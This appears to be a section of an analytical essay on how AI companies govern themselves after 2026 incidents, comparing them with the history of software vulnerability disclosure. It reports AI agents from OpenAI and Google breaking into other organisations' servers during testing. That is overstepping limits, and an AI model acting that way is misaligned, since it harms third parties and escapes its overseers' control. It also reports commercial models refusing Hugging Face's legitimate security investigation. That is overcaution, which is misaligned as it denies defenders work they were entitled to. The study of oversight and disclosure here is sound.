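Customers can take their business elsewhere, but they complain about the problems that affect them. When Hugging Face's security team tried to analyse the July attack with leading commercial models, the models refused because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines, and publicly reported the switch. OpenAI soon admitted Hugging Face to its programme for trusted security users.

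Complaining worked in this case, but the complaint was that the safeguards were too strict. A customer has much less reason to object when an agent breaks into someone else's server. The organisations in the table were not harmed as buyers of a faulty product, and most had no contract to cancel. An AI company therefore has the same weak incentive as the vendor in the toy model of patching.

Investors can quickly hurt a company if they think an incident will reduce its profits. On the evening that Google confirmed the break-ins, shares in its parent company, Alphabet, were up 0.25 percent. One after-hours price is very weak evidence, particularly for a company that earns so much from advertising, but the price would probably have fallen if shareholders had been alarmed.

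The press succeeded with Google where everyone else had failed. The Wall Street Journal asked about the incidents, and Google confirmed them the same week. A journalist already had the story, which made *q* almost one and changed Google's prospects. But reporters depend on somebody telling them where to look, and they can't demand documents. Forlini pointed out that OpenAI's 37-page report left out the instructions OpenAI had given the agents. OpenAI did not respond when Fortune asked about them.

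### Who gets the dangerous models

AI companies have also made rules about what they release. In 2021 the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include large AI companies, published recommendations for responsible publication. It asked researchers to discuss how others might misuse their work and asked conferences to consider this when choosing papers. These requests applied to papers, but by 2026 the most contested decisions were about who could use a finished model, which conference reviewers don't control.

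Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected organisations a model that is very good at finding vulnerabilities, so they can defend themselves before others have anything similar. It began with launch partners, and Anthropic then added more than 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software. Individual security professionals can apply to a separate scheme for fewer restrictions on some models. OpenAI has its own schemes, Daybreak and Trusted Access for Cyber, and Hugging Face has joined Trusted Access for Cyber.

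Anthropic has done much of what it promised under Glasswing. By 22 May 2026, it had reported flaws to the maintainers of 281 open-source projects. But it alone decides who takes part. The Comcast employees writing for Aspen Digital consider this a mistake even if the company means well. No single company knows what software every power grid and telephone network runs, so it may leave out important defenders. A company inside the programme may gain an advantage over a competitor outside it, and the competitor can't tell whether it was excluded for a good reason.

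They want a public framework that answers five questions. Compared with what is known about Glasswing, their answers look like this:

| Question | Aspen Digital's answer | Glasswing |
|---|---|---|
| Who is eligible? | Organisations whose failure would endanger the public or the economy, or that are well placed to find flaws, under published criteria | Launch partners, then over 40 organisations responsible for critical software |
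| What must they do? | Keep the model secure, test in an organised way and share what they learn | Use it for defence; since May 2026 they may share findings with outsiders |
| In what order do they get access? | In phases, so repairs can start before access widens | Launch partners first |
| Who coordinates? | Existing government advisory bodies and industry councils | Anthropic |
| Who sets the rules? | A public process, with penalties stated in advance | Anthropic |

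Hugging Face's experience supports their worry about gaps. Many AI developers depend on the site, yet OpenAI added it to the trusted programme only after OpenAI's own agents had broken into it. Published criteria might have led someone to ask earlier why it wasn't included.

The proposal is weaker on enforcement. Its supporters say the authority already exists and only needs to be put into practice, but the bodies they name can call a meeting and can't make Anthropic admit a water company it has turned down. The supporters also credit CERT/CC and its successors with creating order through predictable rules, and mention Bugtraq as part of the earlier disorder. But finders' freedom to publish on Bugtraq helped push CERT/CC to set a deadline, and an organisation that Anthropic turns down has no comparable threat to make.

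### Promises to pause and to let outsiders in

Some companies have promised to restrain themselves. Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy ties a model's safeguards to the danger it poses, and included a pledge to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

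Anthropic says the revision reflects its current understanding of AI and of how to reduce catastrophic risk. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months explaining whether it thinks it should continue developing and releasing its models, and outside parties review these reports. The reports are useful because they give critics something to argue with, but publishing them is also a much smaller sacrifice for the company than stopping work.

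Anthropic's pledge to pause was fragile largely because a company that pauses suffers the consequences itself while its rivals catch up. When Project Zero publishes a vulnerability after its 90-day deadline, by contrast, the vendor suffers most of the consequences. Other companies could have made Anthropic's pledge easier to keep by adopting one like it, but no rival could make another do so. Anthropic could then drop the pledge without breaking an agreement with anyone.

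In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its work and delayed a model while it reconsidered its safety practices. By then the Hugging Face attack had become public and officials had started asking questions. This exposure seems to have restrained OpenAI, at least for a while, when a promise made in advance had not, though the company may also have been frightened by what its agents had done.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for an industry-wide slowdown. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Elon Musk endorsed the idea. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei also committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work within the company. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

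If the companies keep this promise, it would raise *q* more than most of their other promises would. An embedded evaluator could have seen the May warnings at OpenAI and asked why the tests were still running. But the benefit depends on the terms of access, which a promise to admit evaluators doesn't settle. METR and Redwood saw a week of transcripts because OpenAI let them. An evaluator who needs the company's approval to publish, or whose access the company can end, is in much the same position as Irregular, whereas a finder in computer security never needed the vendor's permission to keep looking.

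On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so "self-police" is a fair description in the title of the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). An auditor could still be useful if the company had to publish the findings, because investors and journalists would then have evidence they currently lack.

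It is too early to judge the September promises by their results, but OpenAI has taken a concrete step on reporting. On 16 September, six days after it finally wrote to Services Australia, it released a framework for reporting incidents, together with six examples of misbehaviour by its models that it had not disclosed before. Outsiders can check whether OpenAI follows the framework the next time something goes wrong.

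### Security was slow too

People who are hopeful about self-governance can reply that software companies behaved at least as badly at first. CERT/CC opened in 1988 and took twelve years to set itself a deadline. In 1997 Microsoft answered a serious report by saying that the problem was not a security flaw, and Cisco sued a researcher as late as 2005. Google's spokesperson, Heather Adkins, gave a similar response to the May break-ins when she said that "the model acted appropriately". If the software industry could go from that to paying strangers for bug reports, AI companies might only need more time.

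AI companies have in some ways moved faster than software vendors did. OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack within a day of finding out and published a long report five weeks later. Nobody sued anyone for discussing the attack, whereas Cisco sued Michael Lynn for discussing a flaw in its routers. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had meant no harm, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

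But software companies changed in large part because the people who found flaws could publish them, and kept that power despite lawsuits and insults. Outsiders have never had the same power to publish what happens in an AI company's internal tests, so ten more years might pass without much improvement. The comparison gives more reason for hope about flaws in models that people can download or use freely, because outsiders can collect their own evidence of those flaws.

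Taking a decade to learn from mistakes may also be more dangerous with AI. The worms of 2001 and 2003 did billions of dollars of damage while the software industry was still working out its security practices. The agents of 2026 did far less harm, partly because of where they happened to end up. Forlini says a similar failure could next affect a bank or a hospital.

Governments may not wait that long. Europe already has reporting rules, although The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that they may not cover the unreleased model that carried out most of the breach in July. Information Age reports that the Medicare breach has strengthened the Australian government's case for introducing dedicated AI safety legislation in 2027.
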